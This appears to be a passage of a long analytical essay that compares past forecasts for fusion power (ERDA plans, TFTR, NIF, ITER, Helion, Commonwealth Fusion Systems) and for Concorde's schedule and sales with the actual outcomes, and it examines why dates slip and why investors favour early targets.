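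The Act left the amount of that money to be set by separate legislation each year. The Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

*Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the 1983 budget was 24 per cent below the level in the Act. Less than three years after the Act set the national goal, the department no longer planned to build either the engineering machine or the demonstration plant. It intended to build one intermediate reactor and let industry judge the rest.

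The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, 25 years later than the date implied a decade earlier, which is a slip rate of 2.5 years per year. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that the committee assumed annual funding would rise to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year. AIP reported that a 1995 review panel still thought 2025 reasonable if the money came. By 2000 the department had no target date, and 2025 passed without a demonstration plant.

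### The case for blaming the budget

Paz-Soldan of Columbia argues that fusion was funded at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history, and that it stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the necessary problems.

There is a good case for counting the 1998 date in ERDA's 1976 plan as an untested forecast rather than a failed one. The planners specified in advance how much funding the date required each year. Actual funding fell so far short that the condition can't reasonably be considered nearly met, and the machines that would have tested the plan's later dates were never built. Congress refused construction money for a compact ignition machine in 1988, and the Department of Energy cancelled the project soon afterwards. The 1995 budget cuts ended plans for a successor to TFTR. Dean thinks the compact machine would probably have achieved ignition by 2004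 if it had been built. He chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, so he is not neutral, but the point about the missing machines doesn't depend on his judgement.

Critics can reply that the country has already spent heavily on fusion. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* puts federal investment in fusion from 1978 to 2023 at $27 billion, which has produced no electricity. But Logic III's $15.5 billion budget was larger, at about $38 billion in 2000 prices, and the planners wanted to spend it in 21 years rather than 45.

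The funding argument rests on an untested forecast, so it can't support the claim that fusion would have arrived on time if governments had paid for it. The forecast might have been right, or it might have been wrong by thirty years. Anyone in 1976 who wanted to know when fusion would arrive, rather than when it could, had to predict how much funding Congress would provide as well as how plasma physics would progress.

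In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, reported that even the programme's most optimistic supporters expected many scientific, engineering and economic challenges. The parts of fusion research that did get their funding offer the best evidence of how much those challenges matter.

### Breakeven with a rising budget

Between fiscal years 1967 and 1977, the US magnetic fusion budget grew almost sevenfold after inflation. If lack of money was the main obstacle, the programme should have met the near-term milestones of those years roughly on time. The first was scientific feasibility, which officials generally took to mean reaching or approaching breakeven.

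| Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1967 | 1977 to 1978 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1971 | 1980, with adequate funding |
| National Research Council, 1978 | About 1983 |
| Department of Energy, 1983 | 1986 |

Over the 16 years between the first forecast and the last, the predicted date slipped by about 8 years, a rate of 0.5. These were the programme's best-funded years, and Congress had added money in response to the 1971 forecast. The forecasts didn't all define the milestone in the same way. The National Research Council's group required a certain product of density and confinement time, which JET had reached by 1991, and a good understanding of how results change with the size of a machine. But no tokamak has yet reached breakeven.

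TFTR was supposed to reach breakeven. ERDA's planners expected it to start in mid-1981, five years after their plan, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982. That overrun ratio of about 1.3 is respectable for a machine of a new size. Its cost rose from the $215 million that Congress authorised to $314 million. The department hoped for breakeven in 1986, but TFTR never achieved it. The Princeton team did not start using deuterium and tritium until 1993, and in 1994 its best shot produced about 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from roughly 40 megawatts of heating, a Q below 0.3. Congress had the machine shut down in 1997.

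Budget pressure contributed to the long wait for tritium, so TFTR is an imperfect test. Still, its builders predicted the construction schedule far better than its physicists predicted the plasma's behaviour.

### Why the plasma lost its heat

A charged particle in a magnetic field moves in a small circle around a field line. In the simplest theory, it can escape only by colliding with other particles. Each collision moves it sideways in a random direction by about the radius of its circle, which is around 4 millimetres for a deuterium nucleus in reactor conditions. A particle moving in random steps of length r needs about (a / r)² collisions to cross a distance a, or about 60,000 for a plasma one metre in radius. Collisions are rare in a very hot plasma, so by this estimate it would hold its heat for many minutes.

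The curved field in a tokamak widens the particles' paths, which considerably shortens the time the plasma keeps its heat, but not enough to stop a reactor from working. Turbulence shortens it much more. The centre of the plasma is far hotter than the edge, and this difference drives small swirls, much as a hot pan drives convection in soup. The swirls carry hot plasma outwards and cooler plasma inwards. Large tokamaks typically lose their heat in about a second or less.

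The planners of the 1970s knew about turbulence. The National Research Council group wrote that it reduced confinement "by a considerable factor" and listed its causes among the unanswered questions. ERDA's staff noted that plasma behaviour should change significantly above about 12 to 23 million degrees, and that experiments on a new Princeton tokamak would show how. In 1978 that machine reached about 60 million degrees without the sudden loss of confinement that some theorists had feared.

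In the early 1980s, experimenters heated their plasmas much harder and unexpectedly found that more heating made the heat leak out faster. The confinement time fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the heating power.

A little algebra shows why this hurt so much. In a steady plasma, the stored energy W equals the heating power P multiplied by the confinement time τ. At the temperatures of interest, the fusion power from a given machine rises roughly as W². Dividing by the heating power gives

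Q ∝ W² / P = P × τ²

If τ stays constant, doubling the heating doubles Q, and breakeven is largely a matter of buying bigger heaters. If τ falls as 1/√P, the two effects cancel and Q doesn't rise at all. (The formula ignores the heat that fusion itself adds to the plasma, which matters little at a Q below 1.)

Researchers then had to build larger machines with stronger currents, or find a way to calm the turbulence. A German team found a way to do the latter in 1982, when its tokamak jumped into a state with much less turbulence near the edge and roughly twice the confinement time. Doubling the confinement time raises Q by a factor of four under the formula above. Designers have relied on this state ever since.

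Supporters of the funding argument may be right that more money would have uncovered both the problem and the remedy sooner, since researchers discovered both through experiments, which need funding. But the planners in 1976 could not have known how long the learning would take, whatever their budget. Their estimate of a reactor's size, however, has held up well. ERDA's staff expected a plasma radius of 2 to 4 metres and a current of about 10 million amperes. ITER's design has a plasma radius of 2 metres and a current of 15 million amperes.

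### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a better test of the funding argument because its money came from the nuclear weapons budget, which fared far better than the magnetic fusion budget. Construction cost about $3.5 billion and finished in 2009, several years late.

Predictions for laser fusion had long been optimistic. In 1978 the National Research Council's group thought it was "perhaps" possible to demonstrate the feasibility of laser fusion within about five years also. The group reported estimates of the required laser energy ranging from hundreds of thousands of joules to several million. The shot that finally worked used 2.05 million joules, which was within that range, but it came about 39 years later than the group had thought possible.

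In 2004 Dean wrote that NIF aimed to ignite a fuel pellet "some time around 2010". Once the facility was running, the official campaign set a deadline of September 2012. At the deadline, the best shots were releasing a few thousand joules of fusion energy, less than one per cent of the laser energy. NIF passed breakeven in December 2022, with the 3.15-megajoule shot, ten years after the deadline and twelve after the date Dean gave. Measured from 2004, the forecast was 6 years and the work took 18, an overrun ratio of 3.

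Physics was again the main reason. Computer simulations had predicted ignition, but the real capsules did not collapse evenly. Tiny flaws in the shell grew as it accelerated inwards, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Even the thin film that held the capsule in place disturbed the implosion. The Livermore team spent a decade smoothing the shells, changing the shape of the laser pulse and making the X-rays compress the capsule more evenly.

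The weapons programme also used the laser for other work, so ignition researchers didn't get every shot. More shots might have saved some years, but limited access is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because when the campaign began the laser was finished and simulations predicted success.

### ITER

ITER, the largest case, grew out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Its partners originally meant to decide on construction in 1998 but postponed the decision. According to Rowberg, one reason was technical uncertainty, which arose partly from American advances in tokamak theory. New simulations of turbulence suggested that the proposed machine might lose heat too fast to ignite. The United States left the project, and the remaining partners redesigned it as a smaller machine with a target Q of 10. The United States later rejoined.

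Seven members signed the agreement to build ITER in November 2006: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The table lists the main official schedules since then, with slip rates that compare each schedule with the one before. "First plasma" is the first time the machine makes a plasma. Deuterium–tritium operation, when the real fuel goes in, matters much more for fusion power.

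| Schedule set | First plasma | Slip rate | Deuterium–tritium operation | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | | | |
| 2008 | 2018 | 1.0 | | |
| 2010 | 2019 | 0.5 | 2027 | |
| 2012 | 2020 | 0.5 | 2027 | 0 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 1.25 | 2035 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 2034, for a different milestone | Not comparable | 2039 | 0.5 |

Between 2006 and 2016, the scheduled date for first plasma slipped by nine years, or 0.9 years per year. Between 2010 and 2024, the scheduled start of deuterium–tritium operation slipped by twelve years, or 0.86 years per year. Both rates are close to the one year per year implied by the old joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. These are successive schedules from one organisation for one machine, so differences between forecasters can't explain the delays.

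The 2034 start of operation in the 2024 schedule is not directly comparable with the 2025 first plasma in the previous plan. That first plasma would have been a brief test at less than one per cent of the full current, in a machine without most of its internal parts. Engineers would then have shut it down for long periods to install them. The new plan drops the test and starts operation with a far more complete machine, ready for a proper research campaign.

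Newspapers reported a nine-year delay to ITER, which would be a slip rate of 1.1 for the eight years since 2016. The delay is smaller for milestones whose definitions did not change. Full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036, a rate of about 0.4, and deuterium–tritium operation moved by four years. However, dropping an early milestone removes an early chance to check whether the schedule is holding, and nobody outside the project will see a plasma in ITER before 2034 even if everything goes to plan.

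The causes of ITER's delays were largely industrial and political, rather than a shortage of money. The members mostly kept paying as the expected cost rose from about €5 billion in 2006 to more than €20 billion, although Congress cut the US contribution almost to nothing in 2008. Each member makes its own share of the parts, so factories on three continents have to produce pieces that fit together to within millimetres. In 2022 engineers found that sections of the vacuum vessel did not match well enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields were cracking, so they had to take apart some of what they had assembled. The pandemic had also slowed the factories.

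ITER has not yet produced a plasma, so turbulence has not caused any of its delays since 2006. Its designers extrapolated its confinement time from smaller tokamaks, and the first real test of that estimate will come in the 2030s. The physics that disrupted fusion schedules in the 1980s could therefore still delay ITER.

The funded projects support only a narrower version of the funding argument. Money determined whether the next machine was built, and in the United States after 1984 it usually wasn't. But even with funding, NIF took three times as long as forecast, and ITER's schedule slipped by most of a year for every year that passed. If ERDA's 22-year programme had also taken three times as long as planned, the Logic III reactor would have arrived in about 2042 even with full funding. This is only an illustration, since one laser can't supply a reliable ratio for a whole programme of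 tokamaks, but full funding is no reason to assume the programme would have finished on time.

### Government targets for demonstration plants

Governments have kept setting dates, and those below all lie in the future.

| Place | Target | Set or restated |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Demonstration plant, DEMO, making electricity in the 2050s | 2018 research roadmap |
| Britain | Prototype plant, STEP, running by 2040 | 2025 |
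| United States | Public research facilities to support private plants in the 2030s | 2025 |
| Japan | Electricity generation from fusion in the 2030s | 2025 |
| China | Engineering test reactor around 2035, commercial demonstration around 2045 | 2025, by the state nuclear company |

The programmes also have different milestones. Britain wants STEP to supply at least 100 megawatts of net power. Japan aims to demonstrate generation, which a machine could do while using more electricity than it makes. China has a similar early aim for BEST, a tokamak in Hefei. Its builders plan to finish it in 2027 and use it to show some electricity generation around 2030. The American plan includes no public demonstration plant and depends on companies to build the first demonstration plants.

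Japan made the most striking change. Until recently, its government expected a demonstration plant around the middle of the century. It moved the target more than a decade earlier even though no Japanese machine had run on deuterium and tritium. Officials gave competition from other countries as the reason, but that is not evidence that fusion will come sooner.

Britain's plan, like ERDA's, depends on future funding. In 2025 the government promised £2.5 billion for fusion over five years, but that period ends a decade before STEP is supposed to run. Later governments and private investors will have to provide the rest of the money.

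Europe's plan to make fusion electricity in the 2050s depends on ITER, whose results were meant to guide the design of the DEMO power plant. ITER's builders started work on the main buildings in 2010 and now expect research to begin in 2034, 24 years later. If Europe waited for ITER to begin deuterium–tritium operation in 2039 and then built DEMO at the same pace, DEMO would start in about 2063. To make electricity in the 2050s, Europe has to build DEMO much faster than ITER's members have built ITER, or begin building before ITER has tested a deuterium–tritium plasma.

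## Private fusion companies and their target dates

The Fusion Industry Association counts more than 50 private fusion companies, twice as many as five years ago, according to TechSpot. Their target dates can be checked sooner than Bhabha's or ERDA's because companies tend to promise results within about ten years. A few older companies have made the same promise several times.

### TAE, Lockheed Martin and General Fusion

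Tri Alpha Energy, now called TAE Technologies, wants to fuse ordinary hydrogen with boron. The reaction produces three helium nuclei, or alpha particles, which gave the company its original name. It produces almost no neutrons but is much harder to start than deuterium–tritium fusion. In the 1990s, before they had private money, the founders proposed the scheme to the US Navy for powering ships. Wallace Manheimer, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, spent months reviewing it with a colleague, and they concluded that it "made absolutely no sense", as he recalled in *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development* (2022). The Navy declined, but private investors have since put in about $1 billion. The company's early target was a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, so at the end of 2026 it is at least six years late.

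Lockheed Martin, the American aircraft and weapons maker, announced in 2014 that it expected to have a prototype of a truck-sized reactor within five years. That date passed at least seven years ago, and the company has shown no working prototype. Lockheed was looking for partners but had no venture investors to please, so the need to raise money can't be the only reason companies give early dates.

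General Fusion, a Canadian company, plans to squeeze a plasma by collapsing a wall of liquid metal around it. In 2021 it announced that a large demonstration machine at Culham in England would start in 2025, but it didn't build the machine in time. The machine would not have generated electricity. On its website, which Manheimer quoted in 2022, the company said it was on course to power homes and businesses "by the 2030s". That could mean 2030 or 2039, so nobody can fairly call it a miss before 2040.

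### Helion's dates from 2014 to 2026

Helion Energy, based near Seattle, has a much fuller record of target dates. Its machines merge two rings of plasma and squeeze them with magnets. As the heated plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils. This current recharges the machine's capacitors, so the design needs no steam turbine.

In 2014, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told the Wall Street Journal that the company hoped to reach net energy gain in three years "if our physics holds", which implied a date of 2017. Y Combinator, which was investing in Helion, repeated the three-year timeline in its own announcement. *HELION* (Anderson, 2025) reprinted the Journal quotation with several later claims that a Reddit user had collected. Most of those claims came from a technology news site and may be paraphrases. The dates from 2021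 onwards are better documented.

| Year stated | Milestone | Target | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Net energy gain | 2017 | At least 9 years late |
| 2015 | 50-megawatt pilot plant | 2019 | At least 7 years late |
| 2016 | Commercial power | 2022 | At least 4 years late |
| 2018 | Breakeven | 2021 | At least 5 years late |
| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris, a prototype | 2024 | At least 2 years late; Helion has dropped the goal |
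| 2023 | Orion, a power plant, online | 2028 | Cannot yet be scored |
| 2023 | Orion at 50 megawatts | About 2029 | Replaced by a later date |
| 2026 | Orion at full power | End of 2030 | Cannot yet be scored |

Kirtley's 2014 forecast was conditional on Helion's physics holding up, but that doesn't excuse the miss, because he was predicting that the physics would hold. ERDA's planners made their dates conditional on a budget, which anyone could check separately from the result. Lack of money is a better excuse for Kirtley, since Y Combinator and its partner were investing only $1.5 million and Helion didn't raise hundreds of millions until 2021. However, the forecasts that Anderson reprints don't mention a budget.

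In 2014, Helion expected to reach breakeven in three years. In 2018 it expected to need a little under three more, and in 2021 it expected to produce net electricity in three years. Between 2014 and 2018, the implied date for breakeven moved from 2017 to 2021, a slip rate of one year per year. Extending the series to 2021 gives the same rate, but net electricity is usually harder to reach than breakeven, so some of the later slip may reflect a more ambitious goal.

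The target date for the 50-megawatt plant has slipped at the same average rate, but less evenly. In 2015 the date was 2019. Under the 2023 contract with Microsoft, the plant was to start by 2028 and reach 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, in about 2029. By November 2026 the date for full power was the end of 2030. The slip rate was 1.25 from 2015 to 2023, about 0.3 from 2023 to 2026, and 1 over the whole period. The recent improvement may partly reflect when the company chose to revise its date. In July 2025 Helion (2025) still described the company as "on track" to supply Microsoft by 2028, and World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant* repeated the one-year ramp-up. If the company still held the 2029 date then, the whole year of slippage came in the next 16 months or so, a rate of 0.75.

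Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) contrasts the new date with Helion's earlier aim of producing electricity by 2028. The two-year difference is not a like-for-like measure of delay, because one date is for starting the plant and the other is for running it at full power.

### What Helion still expects in 2028

Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) traces the change through the company's website and public remarks. On its website in December 2025, Helion still promised at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up. During 2026 it removed its prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028, and Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now gives 2028 for "initial operations". Jackie Siebens, the public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts in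 2028. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year.

Neuhauser couldn't establish whether "connected" includes supplying any electricity. A plant can be connected to the grid and only draw power from it. If that counts, Helion could meet its 2028 date without reaching the demonstration-plant milestone.

The company has also changed the goal for Polaris, its seventh prototype. In 2021 the goal was net electricity, but now it is "electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy end up as electricity in the capacitors. According to Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, the word "net" wasn't as clear as the company had intended and didn't fit the prototype's commercial purpose. But as Neuhauser points out, "net electricity" is a common term for generating more electricity than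 the machine consumes.

Helion could generate electricity from fusion without producing net electricity. Polaris's capacitors hold about 50 megajoules. Suppose a pulse uses all of it and the circuit recovers 95 per cent, the efficiency that Kirtley discusses in Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. Without any fusion, 47.5 megajoules would come back, so fusion would have to add more than 2.5 megajoules to produce net electricity. If it added 0.1, Helion could announce electricity from fusion even though the capacitors ended the pulse with 2.4 megajoules less than they started with. If the circuit recovered only 80 per cent, fusion would need to add 10 megajoules to break even.

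This recovery is Helion's main technical attraction, because it lowers the fusion gain that the plant needs. Two physicists published papers in 2026 doubting that the plasma would perform well enough. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admitted that he was pessimistic about every fusion company. Karl Lackner concluded that a power plant probably couldn't keep the fuel nuclei much hotter than the electrons, which the design requires. Hot electrons don't fuse, but they radiate energy away and take up part of the pressure that the magnets can hold. Helion has replied that its circuits recover more energy than older estimates assume and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool.

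Helion (2026) reported that its Polaris machine had exceeded 150 million degrees and become the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium. Neither result shows whether the plant can generate more electricity than it uses, and most scientists and energy specialists consider grid electricity by 2028 highly improbable, according to NEI Magazine's *Helion advances fusion energy program*. Helion's second customer is the steelmaker Nucor, and the target date for a plant at one of Nucor's mills is 2030, according to GeekWire.

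### Commonwealth Fusion Systems, SPARC and ARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said that year that it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years, which implies 2033. The company planned to build SPARC, a compact tokamak in Massachusetts that would pass scientific breakeven but generate no electricity, and then ARC, a power plant.

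In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected SPARC to demonstrate net fusion energy by 2025. By 2025 it was aiming for a first plasma in 2026 and net fusion energy in 2027, so the breakeven date had slipped two years in four, or half a year per year. In August 2026 Mumgaard described the machine as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The same month Shankland wrote that it would start in the "coming months", producing a first plasma and then gradually more powerful pulses before any attempt at a Q above 1. The demonstration is therefore at least a year behind the 2025 target.

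The date for the power plant has barely moved since the 2018 forecast. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, should deliver power in the early 2030s. That gives a slip rate of about zero over eight years, far better than Helion's. In the same article, Mumgaard is less specific, promising commercial fusion on the grid "in the 2030s".

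However, ARC's date has held partly because the company has shortened the time between the two machines. With SPARC's breakeven due in 2025 and ARC in 2033, engineers would have had eight years to learn from SPARC before finishing ARC. If breakeven comes in 2027, they will have six at most. SPARC has already taken more than five years to build, even though it has no turbine or equipment to breed tritium. If ARC took as long, construction would have to begin by about 2028, when SPARC may have been running well for only a few months, to finish in 2033. Commonwealth is developing the two in parallel, which saves time if SPARC behaves as expected but could cause long delays if it doesn't.

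Supplying power on time would make ARC a demonstration plant, but not necessarily a commercial one.

### What the industry expects

In the Fusion Industry Association's latest annual survey, well over half of the responding companies expected commercially viable fusion within 15 years, or by 2041. *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* cites this result without giving the exact share or the number of companies that responded. Only about fifty fusion companies exist, so the majority is probably a few dozen at most.

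The companies have an interest in sounding confident, and those that have closed don't respond. Even so, 2041 is much later than the target dates Helion and Commonwealth are promoting. We can't tell from the result whether most companies expect fusion in the early 2030s or only just before the limit.

Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that he was "confident" of a pilot plant making net electricity by the late 2030s, TechSpot reported. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. If ARC succeeds in the early 2030s, it would be several years ahead of the pilot-plant date, but the date for a commercial reactor would remain uncertain.

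### Why this period might be different

The best argument for taking the new dates seriously is the magnets. Commonwealth winds its coils from high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance in stronger magnetic fields than older superconductors can stand. The plasma pressure that a tokamak can hold rises roughly with the square of the field, and the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure. Power therefore rises with the fourth power of the field:

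power per unit volume ∝ B⁴

Doubling the magnetic field allows up to 16 times as much fusion power from the same volume. SPARC's top field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is about 5.3, so SPARC could produce nearly 30 times as much power per unit of volume. That is why SPARC can aim for a Q of 10 with about a quarter of ITER's radius.

A large prototype magnet coil worked in 2021, as did a pulsed coil in 2024, and by August 2026 the company had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets, Shankland reports. Brandon Sorbom, the company's chief science officer, recalls that reviewers expected the design to pass breakeven and worried only about whether anyone could build the magnets. To reach breakeven, the physicists can run SPARC either at full field with the plasma in its ordinary turbulent state or at a lower field in the calmer state that the German team discovered in 1982.

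This is a stronger position than TFTR's builders had in 1976, when nobody knew how much heat the plasma would lose at high power. But simulations also predicted ignition at NIF, and confidence before a fusion machine starts hasn't been a reliable guide to how it will perform.

Even Manheimer, who thinks all the start-ups will fail, calls the higher field "an unquestioned benefit" for the plasma. By Manheimer's formulas, a tokamak producing three gigawatts of fusion power needs a radius of 11 or 12 metres at 5 tesla but only 5 or 6 at 9 tesla. But a smaller machine has to pass its power through a smaller wall. Manheimer puts the neutron power striking each square metre of wall at 0.7 megawatts in ITER, 0.8 in SPARC and 2.3 in an earlier design for ARC.

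ARC therefore needs, in Manheimer's count, "5 miracles" within ten years:

- a wall that survives this bombardment;
- a way to keep the plasma current going;
- control of the heat that fusion itself adds;
- heating equipment that works unshielded inside the vessel;
- efficiencies close to the best that engineers can hope for.

Some of this is out of date. Manheimer treats SPARC as a machine that runs continuously, but Commonwealth designed it for pulses of about ten seconds. The ARC in those calculations produces 500 megawatts of fusion power, too little for the 400 megawatts of electricity now planned, so the design has clearly changed. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the new plant's physics. The wall problem remains, because higher output doesn't make it easier to solve and SPARC's short pulses won't test how the wall withstands months of neutron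 damage.

Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton plasma physicist, argued in 2019 that companies that had produced hardly any fusion neutrons were in no position to promise electricity. Manheimer wrote in 2022 that no start-up had produced even one neutron as energetic as those from deuterium–tritium fusion. Polaris has since run on that fuel, so Manheimer's absolute claim no longer holds, but no company has reached breakeven.

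Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, notes that most of these critics are retired fusion scientists with no employer or sponsor to please. They are therefore freer to speak than Helion's staff, but they can still have a stake in the debate. Manheimer has argued for decades for a rival use of fusion, making fuel for ordinary nuclear reactors, and some of the argument rests on a denial of the climate crisis that most climate scientists would reject. Manheimer has also been too pessimistic before, giving laser fusion little weight until NIF succeeded. The prediction that fusion power won't reach the grid this century can't be confirmed until 2101, though a single working plant would refute it.

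Private capital is another real change. Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, about 30 per cent of the industry's total, which is therefore roughly $13 billion. Companies can build the next machine without waiting for Congress. But more than 50 companies share that money, and it is only about a third of what Logic III would have cost in 2000 prices, or less after adjusting for inflation since then. Manheimer compares fusion to rocketry, where private firms overtook NASA only after the government had spent half a century developing the technology.

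Regulation has also become lighter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted in 2023 to regulate fusion differently from fission, which a press summary in Helion's *News & media* calls "a big win for the fusion industry". In June 2026 Helion received two licences for Orion from Washington State's health department, one for radioactive materials and one for emissions to the air (Helion, 2026). Lighter regulation could save years once a company has a plant to license. Licensing delays don't explain the earlier missed dates, because Helion's machines never got far enough to need a power-plant licence.

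Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes much of investors' new interest in fusion to the electricity that data centres need for artificial intelligence. Microsoft signed its contract with Helion years before any plant existed, and buyers in a hurry may accept a high price for the first power. Demand can bring in money and customers earlier, but engineers still have to make the plasma and the reactor wall work.

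### Why early dates attract money

An investor values money less the longer it takes to arrive. If investors want a return of r a year, a payoff of V after T years is worth

V / (1 + r)^T

today. Suppose they demand 30 per cent a year, which is plausible for a risky start-up. A stake that will pay $1 billion in 15 years is then worth about $20 million now, and the same stake paying out in five years is worth about $270 million. A founder who moves the date forward by a decade makes the company look nearly 14 times as valuable without improving the machine.

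Investors who prefer early dates can distort the dates the public hears, even if no founder lies. If fifty founders each give their best guess, the money will go disproportionately to those who guessed too early. Those companies can then afford the staff and publicity to spread their dates more widely.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in fusion. TechSpot reports that companies struggle to raise money without a clear route to revenue. Helion (2021) put the $500 million it had raised and its 2024 target for net electricity in the same headline. Neuhauser writes that bold claims helped Helion raise a total of $1.5 billion, though this is a reporter's judgement, and the technology itself may have attracted the investors.

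Helion missed its 2024 target for net electricity but has kept raising money. Weeks after the year ended, it raised $425 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Helion Energy snags $425 million to commercialize fusion energy by 2028*. In June 2026 it raised another $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and Kirtley promised electricity for customers "this decade, not the next". A week after Neuhauser reported the weaker goals, Helion added $35 million to the round, as Stiffler reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (2026). Those investors may have committed earlier, so the timing alone proves little.

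Commonwealth has raised more than twice as much as Helion, despite promising grid power several years later. Its $1.8 billion round in 2021 followed a successful magnet test, so investors evidently back working hardware as well as early dates. The industry raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, while nearly all the other companies were aiming for the 2030s.

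Investors can also make funding conditional on results. Helion's 2021 deal provided $500 million, with a further $1.7 billion if the company reached certain milestones. The rounds it announced in 2021, January 2025 and June 2026 add up to $1.39 billion of the $1.5 billion it had raised by June 2026. Unless the later rounds counted towards the conditional money, investors can have paid hardly any of it. Yet Manheimer wrote in 2022 that Helion had attracted $2.2 billion, which matches the $500 million plus the whole conditional sum. Counting conditional money can make a company look richer before it meets its targets.

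Microsoft's contract with Helion includes penalties if Helion misses its 2028 target, though neither company has published the size of those penalties. They give Helion a reason to keep any delay short, and also to prefer the easiest reading of "begin operations".

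## Supersonic airliners: predicted and actual dates and sales

Unlike most fusion forecasts, those for Concorde can be compared with final results. The Anglo-French airliner cruised at twice the speed of sound and carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. Its backers predicted both when it would fly and how many they would sell. Concorde was six years late, but the manufacturer's sales forecast was too high by a factor of about 18, which did far more damage than the delay.

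### Concorde's schedule

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. The following month The Engineer, a British trade magazine, reported that they expected a first flight in 1966 and aircraft ready for service in 1970.

| Milestone | Forecast in 1962 | Actual date | Years forecast | Years taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | 1966 | March 1969 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
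| Passenger service | 1970 | January 1976 | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |

The forecast for Concorde was fairly good for such a new kind of aircraft. As of 1963, no aircraft had spent more than an hour at Mach 2, and Concorde had to do it for hours at a time with passengers on board. Its test pilots flew more than 5,000 hours before it entered service, over three times as many as Boeing needed for the 747. By comparison, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) took three times as long as forecast to reach breakeven.

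Concorde took 1.75 times as long as predicted to reach both milestones. It first flew in 1969, after seven years instead of four. Applying the same ratio at that point to the eight years predicted for passenger service would have given 14 years, and so the correct date of 1976. The match may be luck, since one aircraft can't establish a rule.

The builders also never ran out of money. Britain came to regret the project, but the agreement was a treaty with no exit clause, so it could not leave without risking huge damages. In 1962 *The Engineer* reported that Britain's half of the cost would be £75 to 80 million, or roughly £155 million for both countries. Development cost just over £1 billion, more than six times as much, though inflation explains part of the increase. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a US government study from about 1980, lists the successive estimates in dollars: $400 million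 in 1965, then $770 million, $1.26 billion, $1.75 billion and, by 1975, $2.63 billion. The final figure was $3.25 billion.

Unlike ERDA's fusion planners, Concorde's engineers got the money, however much they needed, and still took 1.75 times as long as planned.

### How many Concordes would sell

In 1967 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation expected to sell at least 250 Concordes. Air France and British Airways took 14 between them, and no other airline bought any, according to FlightGlobal's review of the industry's old predictions.

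According to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, the two airlines, both state-owned, paid for only nine of the 14 aircraft, at $80 million each. The governments gave them the other five after production ended in 1979. The manufacturer's sales forecast was 18 times too high if all 14 are counted, and 28 times too high if only the nine paid for are counted. The schedule was wrong by a much smaller factor.

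IATA's sales forecast was about 90 times the number of Concordes delivered, though the comparison is a little unfair because the forecast also included an American airliner that nobody built. IATA was predicting how many supersonic airliners airlines would buy if manufacturers offered them.

The manufacturers had some evidence of demand. Airlines had taken out more than 100 options on Concorde, according to Forecast International's *Boom Supersonic* (2025), an analyst's review of a later project. But an option only reserves a place in the queue. It costs an airline little and protects it if a rival is right about supersonic travel. The airlines could therefore have taken out options to avoid being left behind, without any of them having decided that the aircraft would make money.

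### Why airlines turned it down

The case for speed was respectable. An aircraft that flies twice as fast can make twice as many trips, so its owner spreads the purchase price and the crew's wages over twice as many seats sold. Roughly,

cost per seat-kilometre = H / v + p × f

where H is the hourly cost of a seat (crew, maintenance and repaying the purchase price), v is the speed, p is the price of fuel and f is the fuel burned per seat-kilometre. Doubling v halves the first term. It does nothing for the second, and supersonic flight makes the second much bigger.

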